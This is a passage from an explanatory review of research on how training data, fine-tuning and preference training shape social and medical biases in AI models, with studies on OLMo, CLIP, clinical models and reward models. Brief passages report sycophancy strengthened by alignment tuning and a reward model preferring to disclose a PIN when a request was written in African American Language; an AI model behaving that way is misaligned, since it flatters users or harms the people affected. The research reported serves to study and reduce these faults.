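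This is good evidence that the models' stereotypes follow the text, but statistical significance says little about how well counts predict any one answer. With about 2,000 pairs, a correlation as low as 0.05 would be significant. (Medical text supplies cases in which counts predict answers badly.)

The bias scores also rose as the model got better at predicting text in general. Across OLMo 2's checkpoints, the correlation between bias score and this general skill was 0.89 to 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.80 to 0.91 for StereoSet. These high correlations are unsurprising, because anything a model learns early in training would correlate with its skill in the same way.

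### What post-training leaves in place

The overall CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed in post-training, but the race score fell by about four points and the gender score rose by three. To test whether the models still represent stereotypes the same way internally, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching on small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

They first ran each sentence normally and recorded how strongly the model preferred the stereotyped version. Next they added random noise to the model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Finally they put back one internal state from the normal run and measured how much of the lost preference returned:

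$$NIE = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. When the post-trained model was given the state from the model before post-training, at the group word in the first layer, recovery was within 0.024 of what it achieved with its own state. Post-training had therefore barely changed how the model represents the group at that point.

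However, the noise removed only part of the gender preference, about 40% in OLMo 2 before post-training. The other 60% didn't depend on the noisy group word and may reflect which of the two alternative words the model assigns a higher probability to in general. The patching results provide no information about that part.

After post-training, the strength of the nine preferences the team measured changed by between −9% and +14%, depending on the model and the type of bias. Three of the increases were statistically significant: gender and profession in OLMo 2, and profession in Qwen2.5. None of the decreases was significant.

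This seems to contradict the first OLMo study, in which fine-tuning changed the women's share by tens of points. The two teams measured different things in different generations of the model. Thaler and colleagues looked at what a model writes when someone asks it to describe a worker, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences. A fine-tuned model may have learned to describe female engineers on request while still finding the stereotyped sentence more natural. A bank that tests its memo writer only with polite requests for a profile could miss this. It should also test the model on half-finished sentences and on the kind of documents its staff actually upload. (Other researchers have set pretraining data against fine-tuning data directly.)

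### Counting people in pictures

Gender can be counted more cleanly in photographs than in text, because a photograph usually shows whether a person looks like a man or a woman, while an auditor of text has to guess whether "she" refers to a nurse mentioned in the same passage. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl. Their software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. It labelled 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

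For each of more than 2,000 words for roles and occupations, researchers took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They used the share showing women to measure bias in the data, then compared it with bias in two kinds of model. CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture, so they measured whether it matched each word more closely with pictures of women or of men. Stable Diffusion generates pictures, so they asked for 100 pictures of each role and counted the women.

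A straight line through the data shares predicted 57% to 71% of the variance in CLIP's scores, depending on which test pictures they used, and 63% to 64% for Stable Diffusion. The team summarises this as 60–70%. The fraction, called R², is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the prediction errors}}{\text{variance of the model's scores}}$$

An R² of 0.64 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. The typical error scales with the square root of that share, so a prediction for a single word is still off by about 60% as much as if the auditor had guessed the average every time. A developer can use such counts to choose which few hundred roles to check first, but they are a poor guide to any one role.

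Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that indirect links explain some of the remaining variation. If "welder" often appears with "helmet", and "helmet" often appears in pictures of men, a model may associate welders with men even if few images captioned "welder" show anyone. Some of the agreement may also be an artefact. One of the systems that helped create the training labels for the data classifier came from the same family as the system that labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures, so the two could make the same mistakes. The Stable Diffusion models were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger, similar collection, rather than on the images the team had counted.

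A high R² doesn't measure amplification. If women's shares of three jobs were 40%, 50% and 60% in the data, a model might draw women in 10%, 50% and 90% of its pictures of those jobs. A straight line would fit these points perfectly, even though the model made the differences between jobs four times as large.

The team tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who weren't white. More than half of the people had no clear race label. About 28% were labeled white, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. If seven of a word's 100 usable pictures show a Black person, the margin of error runs from about 2% to 12%. Most roles would fall in that range, so real differences between them would be hard to tell from chance. Gender differences are much easier to detect because gender shares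 can range from almost none to almost all.

Race labels are also less certain. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.65, and with the classifier at 0.64. Such errors blur any relationship that exists, so the null result isn't evidence that racial bias comes from somewhere other than the data. The images do contain a strong racial skew. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high in pictures whose captions used crime words as in the collection overall. The team couldn't establish how much of the racial skew the models absorb.

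### Comparing 26 datasets

Researchers can also study the influence of data by comparing many models trained on different datasets. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether each model placed one racial, gender or age group closer than another to pleasant words and pictures. As a check, they included harmless pairs such as flowers and insects.

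They then used a regression to separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of model design, model size and amount of data. Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. Models trained on most of the other collections had effect sizes 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person". The difference was largest for a collection that a neural network had filtered to improve model performance, a method similar to the quality filters that developers use on text.

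The regression combined all the tests, including those on flowers and insects, into one estimate for each dataset. A model that understands pictures better will associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly, which raises its bias score without harming anyone. Better models could therefore explain part of the apparent increase in bias from filtered datasets. The separate results for performance support this explanation. Better models had stronger flower and instrument associations in every combination of text and images, but for race the correlation with performance was significant only when the test used images alone (r = 0.35). For gender, where the expected bias favours women, the correlation was negative in two combinations.

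### Why a correlation isn't enough

All the comparisons so far leave the cause uncertain. Corpora resemble one another because they copy the same web, which reflects the same labour market, so counts from Dolma would probably predict fairly well how a model trained on a different crawl behaves. Within one corpus, pronouns also tend to occur with other gendered words. Passages about nurses that contain "she" are more likely to contain women's first names and words such as "caring", and a model could learn to associate nurses with women from those words. If a developer balanced only the pronouns, the model might keep its bias.

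Researchers can determine how a feature of the training text affects a model by changing only that feature, retraining the model with the same design, size and training schedule, and comparing the results. Because retraining is expensive, they have done this mostly with small models.

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They trained four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on web text from Common Crawl, on Wikipedia, or on both. BERT is tiny and dated now, but the design of the experiment is still useful. To measure gender bias, they had the model fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse", and corrected for its general preference:

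$$\log \frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}} - \log \frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}$$

Here p is the pronoun's probability with the job title present, and π is its probability with the title hidden. If naming the job doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If both probabilities change by the same factor, the score is zero.

As the models grew, those trained on web text produced more negative statements about demographic groups, while those trained on Wikipedia became more stereotyped about gender. The training texts differed in similar ways, with more negative sentiment about the groups in the web text and more male pronouns in Wikipedia's articles about occupations. A developer who chose Wikipedia to reduce negative statements would therefore have got a model with stronger gender stereotypes about occupations. Since the training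 was otherwise the same, the difference must come from the data. But Wikipedia also differs from the web in topics, style and much else, so the experiment can't show that the pronouns were responsible.

Yahia and colleagues had a finer test in the DataDecide models: 25 models of a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different recipe for the data. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, and the gender scores from 55.0% to 66.6%. The recipes clearly made some difference, but few of their effects followed a simple rule:

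- Removing Reddit from Dolma moved the gender scores towards 50% on both benchmarks. On race, one benchmark went up and the other down.
- Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality classifier raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another.
- A mixture of three parts DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and one part Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than a model trained on either one alone (61.9% and 61.0%).

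Some of these differences may be chance, because the comparison included only one training run per recipe. The same team examined ten smaller Pythia models trained on identical data, which differed only in their random starting points and the order of the text. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points, and their physical appearance scores by 19.4. A change of two or three points after a single retraining is therefore weak evidence that the new data had an effect. A careful experiment would train several models on each version of the data, which would multiply the training cost.

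### Cheaper retraining

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, propose using BabyLMs to run such experiments with less computing. These models are trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. Training the one they chose takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

A small model is a useful stand-in for a larger one only if it reacts to changes in the same way. The team applied about eight established treatments for bias to BERT and to the BabyLM, and measured how each one shifted bias and performance. The correlation between the two models' shifts was 0.98. A high correlation is easy to get with so few treatments and a method that looks for the best-matching combination of the two measures. Still, the treatments mostly moved both models in the same direction.

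They then balanced the BabyLM's training text by adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered term. For "she fixed his car", they would add "he fixed her car". This made the corpus 59% larger, so any change in the model might come from the extra repetition rather than the balancing. To check this, they trained another model on a corpus in which they had duplicated an equal number of random sentences.

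Both models lost some performance. The steady growth in bias stopped in the model with reversed sentences, while bias fell only slightly in the model with random duplicates. The comparison separates the effect of gender balance from that of repetition, which counting an existing corpus could not do, and it is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias. However, reversing every gendered sentence is demanding because it produces some false sentences, such as ones about men giving birth.

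The BabyLM fills in missing words and learned from a corpus tens of thousands of times smaller than OLMo 2's, so a model that writes memos might not respond in the same way. No theory yet predicts a model's behaviour from its data, so there is no formula for scaling up such a result. Stella Biderman and others argue in a 2026 position paper, *Don't Just "Fix It in Post"*, that a science of AI has to study how models change as they train. Yahia and colleagues cite it to support the view that finished models reveal little about where their bias came from. For now, a developer who wants to know what a change to the corpus will do has to train at least a small model on the changed corpus, preferably several times, and measure the effect.

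## Race, sex and disease in medical text

Pronoun counts in Dolma predicted fairly well what OLMo's base model wrote about occupations, but counts of diseases and patient groups have predicted much less well what models write about patients. The right counts are also harder to determine, because many diseases are more common in some groups. About 24% of American women have arthritis, compared with 19% of men, so a corpus that links arthritis with women may be accurate.

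### Eighteen diseases in RedPajama

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched the 1.2 trillion tokens of RedPajama for mentions of 18 diseases and for words naming racial groups and genders. The text comes from C4, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and a question-and-answer site. To find the diseases, they used standard medical headings and extra terms that clinicians suggested. In the main analysis, they counted a co-occurrence when a word for a racial group or gender appeared within 50 words of a disease term.

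About 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, while about 43.27% had a gender term. Both percentages are approximate because the published counts imply different totals, about 12 million mentions for the first and 20 million for the second. The table shows the racial terms by group.

| Group | Share of racial terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
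| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The share for Black people is almost four times their share of the population. Some of this excess comes from the method, because "Black" also matches "black stools", a symptom of internal bleeding, just as "white" matches "white blood cells". Writers also tend to leave a white person's race unstated, as in Common Crawl.

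Zack and others had earlier asked GPT-4 to write case descriptions for the same diseases. Hansen and colleagues compared these cases with their counts from RedPajama and found mixed results. Black people were slightly over-represented in text about hypertension and hugely over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic people were under-represented in text about tuberculosis but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of its text, or learn it indirectly by linking a group with poverty and poverty with illness. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 learned from text that RedPajama lacks, which cannot be ruled out because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

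### Counts, model rankings and real prevalence

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, removed that uncertainty by testing Pythia and Mamba, two families of small models trained only on the Pile. For each of 89 diseases, they ranked demographic groups in up to three ways:

- by how often the group's terms appear within 250 tokens of the disease in the Pile
- by how probable a model finds ten sentences such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients"
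- by real prevalence in the United States, for the 15 diseases with consistent official figures.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of groups, C is the number of pairs of groups that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The table gives the figures for diabetes.

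| Group | Mentions near "diabetes" in the Pile | Cases per 10,000 people | Rank by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 4 |

Only one of the ten possible pairs, Black and Asian people, is in the same order by mentions and by prevalence, so tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Llama 3's ranking has a tau of −0.6 against prevalence.

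Across the 15 diseases, tau between the Pile-trained models' rankings of demographic groups and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the Pile's counts, especially for gender, but often differed from them on which racial group came first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the Pile's counts put Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89 diseases. The models did not follow the counts more closely for diseases that the Pile mentions more often. An auditor with the exact training text would therefore have predicted these rankings badly.

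Chen and colleagues also tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, whose training data differ. No model's tau against real prevalence exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. Alignment training, meaning fine-tuning on example answers or preference data, changed which group the models ranked first without making the rankings more accurate. In English, the base version of Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases. Meta's chat version did so for 86, and a version that other developers trained on preference data for 54. Tau for all three versions was between −0.17 and −0.14.

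The language of the test mattered more. Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for all 89 diseases in Spanish, and white people first for all 89 in Chinese and French. The smaller Qwen model favoured Asian people in English and Chinese, and Black people in Spanish and French. Chen and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that the mixture of pretraining data matters more than later training.

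These results also cast doubt on the test. Llama 3 ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English, which could happen if it assigned a higher probability to the word "Asian" in such sentences, whatever the disease. Ali and colleagues corrected for such general differences in probability in their test of pronouns and jobs, but Chen and colleagues averaged the raw scores. The low agreement is therefore weaker evidence that models lack medical knowledge than it appears to be.

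### Choosing a target

Part of the mismatch for diabetes arises because the number of mentions tends to grow with the size of a group, while prevalence is a rate. Multiplying each group's rate by its share of the US population gives a rough estimate of how cases are divided among these five groups. White people have about 50% of the cases and 48% of the mentions. The figures are 16% and 27% for Black people, 25% and 9% for Hispanic people, 7% and 11% for Asian people, and 2% and 5% for Indigenous people.

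Ranking the groups by cases instead of rates gives nearly the same order as in the Pile and raises tau from −0.8 to 0.6. The Pile underrepresents Indigenous people relative to their rate of diabetes, which is the highest of any group, but mentions them about three times as often as their number of cases would suggest. The ten test sentences also mix the two measures, since "[disease] patients are usually [group]" is about cases and "[disease] is more common in [group] patients" is about rates.

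An auditor could also compare the corpus with the general population, or check whether each mention of a group serves a medical purpose. Suppose an inherited kidney disease affects 50 of every 10,000 mainlanders and 200 of every 10,000 islanders. Islanders are 20% of the population, so they make up half of the patients. In a corpus, 1,000 passages about the disease name a group: 650 name mainlanders and 350 name islanders. Doctors read them all and find the group clinically relevant in 600 of the mainlander passages and 150 of the islander passages. Most of the other 200 islander passages are crime reports.

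| Target | Islanders' share should be | Verdict on the actual 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 20% | Too many mentions of islanders |
| Match the patients | 50% | Too few mentions of islanders |
| Name a group only where clinically relevant | No fixed share | 250 needless mentions, 200 of them of islanders |

The repairs also conflict. Deleting the 250 needless mentions leaves counts of 600 and 150, which match the population exactly but match the patients less closely than before.

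Population shares are the easiest target to apply because a census supplies the numbers. But they ignore real differences in disease, and Hansen and colleagues warn that they could leave small groups such as Pacific Islanders almost unrepresented. Disease rates suit a model that helps with diagnosis or generates realistic patients for training doctors. But they vary between countries and require good statistics, which Chen and colleagues found for only 15 of 89 diseases. A higher rate may also result from poverty, and a model could treat it as an inborn tendency. Clinical relevance is closest to how a careful doctor writes, but someone has to read the passages, and doctors will disagree about some of them.

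Hansen and colleagues conclude that there is no clear "ideal distribution" and that the right one depends on what the model is for. An auditor should therefore state the target distribution before counting anything, as banks are expected to do under Veritas, because choosing it afterwards could make almost any corpus pass or fail.

Some uses require accurate results for each group as well as equal treatment. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports on four models that answered a standard depression questionnaire as simulated Americans. The models' scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every demographic group that could be compared with national survey data. A model that added four points to everyone's score would pass a test for gaps between groups but still misrepresent every group.

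### A curated medical corpus

Developers might try to avoid these problems by training on better text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) assembled HC4, a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens, mostly from research papers and abstracts, with a little text from clinical guidelines and medical wikis. They trained nine small models, one for each combination of design (GPT-2, Llama 3 or Mistral) and training data (HC4 or an equal amount of text from one of two web-based corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb).

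To test opioid prescribing, the team took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the mention of pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They compared the probability of each of nine opioids with and without the patient's ethnicity, sex or age group named in the text. The score is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely, so it runs from −9 to 9. Each cell below gives the scores for the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral designs, in that order.

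| Patient described as | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −3, 9, 6 | −1, 6, −5 | −9, 8, −3 |
| White | 4, 3, 1 | −7, −3, −1 | −7, 6, −1 |
| Female | −3, 1, 7 | 9, 3, 4 | −5, 7, 3 |
| Male | 0, 5, 3 | 9, 0, 5 | −4, 6, 0 |
| A child | 5, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, −4, 1 |
| Elderly | −2, −4, −2 | 3, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 1 |

The curated corpus had its clearest effect on how models treated age. All three HC4 models leaned towards opioids for children and away from them for the elderly, while none of the other six leaned away from opioids for the elderly. In a separate sentiment test, the HC4 models tended to write more neutrally about ethnic groups. But curation did not remove the differences by ethnicity or sex, and a model's design often mattered as much as its training text. Among the HC4 models, describing a patient as American Indian made all nine opioids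 more likely in the Llama 3 design, but in the GPT-2 design more opioids became less likely than became more likely.

The score counts drugs and ignores the size of each change, so a small but consistent rise adds as much as a doubling. It also compares each patient with an unlabelled one rather than with good practice, so it would record a doctor's caution about giving opioids to a frail 85-year-old as bias even if that caution were sound. Each cell comes from only one model per design, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models have fewer than 180 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of these sensitivities to fade in larger models.

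### Race in hospital notes

Clinical models process text that is more like hospital notes than web text. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied a 2019 model trained on notes from one American hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black male" into 98 sentences and measured how they changed the probability of words such as "refused" and "agreed". Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in word frequency in the notes. For example, "refused" was twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

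The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that most of the bias arises in the model and not in its data. The published frequencies for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which implies a sample of only about 2,100 words. The notes also seldom state a patient's race, which the hospital recorded in a separate table, so a model given only the notes could rarely have identified which ones described Black patients.

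Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race mentioned in 4.3% of the discharge summaries they drew from the same database. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and looked for the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, this feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the models judged many more patients at risk of becoming belligerent, and never mentioned race in their explanations. A count of racial terms would miss most of the text from which a model could infer race.

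The models also exaggerated associations. When Ahsan and Wallace asked for descriptions of patients with uterine fibroids, which are more common in Black women, 99% of the patients one model described were Black. A model might therefore misrepresent disease rates even if its training corpus matched the real ones.

Recent evidence on pain treatment is more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. In the larger of its two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were practically equal, but the evidence on opioids was less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The result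 doesn't show whether these models learned from balanced text or whether later training suppressed a bias.

Responses differed much more between models than between patients. The white male patient used for comparison received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The expert's reference answer was the low dose in all 50 clinician-written cases. A model that gives nearly everyone the high dose treats the groups equally, but its answers differ from the expert's for nearly every patient.

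## Fine-tuning data: classifiers, preference ratings and hidden traits

A bank that fine-tunes a language model can read its own loan memos but usually not the web text the developer trained the model on. If the memos have most of the influence on the finished system, auditing them lets the bank find and correct most of the system's faults without help. But even perfect memos will change little if most of the influence comes from the web text.

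### Two classifiers in 2022

Many researchers had warned that stereotypes in a pretrained model would carry over into whatever developers built from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 model, into two classifiers, programs that give each text one label from a fixed list.

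The occupation classifier had to name a person's job from an online biography. It learned from more than 400,000 biographies in Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations, with every "he" and "she" deleted. For each occupation y, the team compared how often the classifier was right about people whose original biographies used each pronoun:

$$\text{ratio}_y = \frac{P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{she}, Y = y)}{P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{he}, Y = y)}$$

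If the classifier recognises 78 of 100 male surgeons but only 60 of 100 female ones, the ratio is 0.77, and a recruiter who uses the classifier to search will miss more of the women. The toxicity classifier was trained on nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The team measured how often this classifier flagged harmless comments as toxic when they contained one of 50 words for social groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

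Before fine-tuning, the team altered the pretrained model. In some runs they added random noise to its word representations, and in others they applied a published method for removing bias from those representations. In the most drastic runs they replaced the pretrained parameters with random ones.

These changes made little difference to the occupation classifier's biases. However strongly the team applied the bias-removal method, the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Across occupations, the biases of the version without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary version. For the toxicity classifier, the correlation was 0.64. Removing pretraining modestly reduced this classifier's typical bias, but its largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

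A regression linked the ratio more strongly to the fine-tuning data than to the pretrained model's pronoun preference. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in the pretrained model's pronoun preference as large as the one the bias-removal method produced for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio, in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts.

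But Steed and colleagues found that editing the fine-tuning data didn't work either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the biases almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals), since it changes the number of biographies of women but not how they are written. After every comment containing a word for an identity group was deleted, the pretrained model still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The deletion worked only on the model without pretraining.

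These results fit a simpler explanation than the title suggests, which is that the web text and the fine-tuning data contained the same stereotypes and either source was enough to teach them, so cleaning only one didn't remove them. In the regression, the fine-tuning data predicted the classifiers' errors better. That is good evidence for these two tasks, but it doesn't follow that a bank could remove a bias by repairing only its own data.

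### Swapping the base model and the fine-tuning set

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. If biases come from the fine-tuning set, the two models trained on Flan should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should.

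The team measured 32 cognitive biases, most of them general errors of judgement. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model recommends what share of a budget to spend, with or without first being asked whether it should exceed 74%. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means the irrelevant detail made no difference. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive.

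To compare all 32 biases at once, the team used the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the members of each group are close together and far from the other group. Grouping the models by pretrained base scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning set scored 0.028, and grouping them randomly scored 0.014. Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning data, but 0.104 is still low, so models with the same base differed a good deal.

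OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the result cannot be attributed to their pretraining text alone. The fine-tuning was also fairly light. The team used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

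*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined Bengali sentiment classifiers built on two pretrained models. When both were fine-tuned on the same dataset, one was consistently biased toward Indian identities and the other toward Bangladeshi ones, so the bias could not have been predicted from the model or the data alone. Yahia and colleagues found that social biases emerge early in pretraining and that later training mostly preserves them. Susceptibility to irrelevant cues, such as a user's suggested answer, seems to depend more on later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never changed their answers in response to such cues, and that alignment tuning made the corresponding internal signal three to five times stronger.

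Later training sometimes shifts a model's behaviour in a direction that the training data don't explain. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't give the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. If half the base model's characters had been women, the share would have been 70%, 73% and 76% after these three stages. The margins of error for the three stages overlap widely, so only the first increase is well established. Carpenters and mechanics remained mostly men at every stage.

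The team then searched the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the cause of the jump. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the chosen occupations referred to men. From these counts, an auditor would have expected little change or a shift toward men. Part of the jump may come from the test, because the base model had to continue a description in the first person while the later versions followed an instruction. Thaler and colleagues found the same mismatch between data and behavior in the first OLMo, and their prompts also differed between the base model and later versions.

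### Why a classifier and a chat model may differ

Starting from pretrained rather than random parameters raised the occupation classifier's accuracy only from 80.4% to 86.3%, because 400,000 labelled biographies are enough to teach most of a task with 28 possible answers. But a chat model couldn't write a sentence without pretraining. A few thousand fine-tuning examples may teach it a format and a tone, but it relies on pretraining for nearly everything it writes about people and jobs that the examples don't cover.

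A bank's system may combine both kinds of behaviour. Suppose the bank trains a model on thousands of past decisions to write memos that end with "approve", "refer" or "decline". That last word is a classifier's label, so it will probably reflect the bank's data. But if the applicant is a beekeeper and no old memo mentions one, the model has to draw on the web text to describe the risks of beekeeping. The bank should therefore check its memos first if it finds a gap in the recommendations, but be more hesitant to blame them for a gap in the descriptions. None of these studies fine-tuned one model for both kinds of work, so this explanation is untested.

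### How raters' choices become behaviour

Most chat models also learn from preference data, in which raters choose between answers. Suppose a developer asks a model to summarise the finances of an applicant whose income fell for four months during maternity leave. Answer A reports that income fell during the leave and has since recovered. Answer B describes the income as irregular and warns that it may fall again. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A.

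The reward model has to give the two answers scores that reproduce this split. Under the usual formula, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, so

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85$$

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier habits. In theory, the trained model gives answer y to request x with probability

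$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_old is the probability before this training, β is the weight on the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training multiplies the odds of A against B by (70/30)^β. The table shows the result if the model always writes either A or B.

| Share of A before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
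|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% |

With β = 3, the answer that 70% of the raters prefer makes up 93% of the output. If the other 30% mostly belong to one group of users, that group will seldom see the answer it prefers. The model's earlier tendencies also affect the result. In the second row, the raters are the same, but a model that rarely wrote A before this training still writes B in about two cases out of five. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result but trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

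Reward models also carry over biases from pretraining, because developers usually build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and the Gemma-based models words about relationships. In earlier work with this test, a Gemma-based reward model scored "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

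The team then trained their own pair of reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another developer's pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000, though that developer's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

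ChatGPT's letters of recommendation for Kelly and Joseph differed in much the same way, emphasizing warmth for her and leadership for him. Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models score such words differently for women and men, so the link to discrimination is only suspected. But their result means that an auditor who has read every preference rating still needs to know which model the developer trained on them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a smaller effect of the same kind, in which reward models slightly favor text from their own base model.

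### Reward models and African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL), which web filters also tend to score low. They started with the 1,843 non-programming requests in RewardBench, each paired with a better and a worse answer and nearly all in mainstream English. They converted these into AAL with software that applies ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

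A reward model is accurate if it gives the better answer a higher score. All 17 models were less accurate in AAL, by one to seven percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. On average, accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. In the PIN example, one model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the answer "1234" in AAL. In mainstream English, another model preferred a caution about interpreting blood tests, but in AAL it preferred an eager offer to interpret them.

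The reward models also gave AAL versions of answers lower scores than the mainstream versions. Even when the request was in AAL, all 17 models scored a mainstream reply higher. That may suit users who prefer mainstream replies, but the raters' data and the reward model determine the style of reply for everyone.

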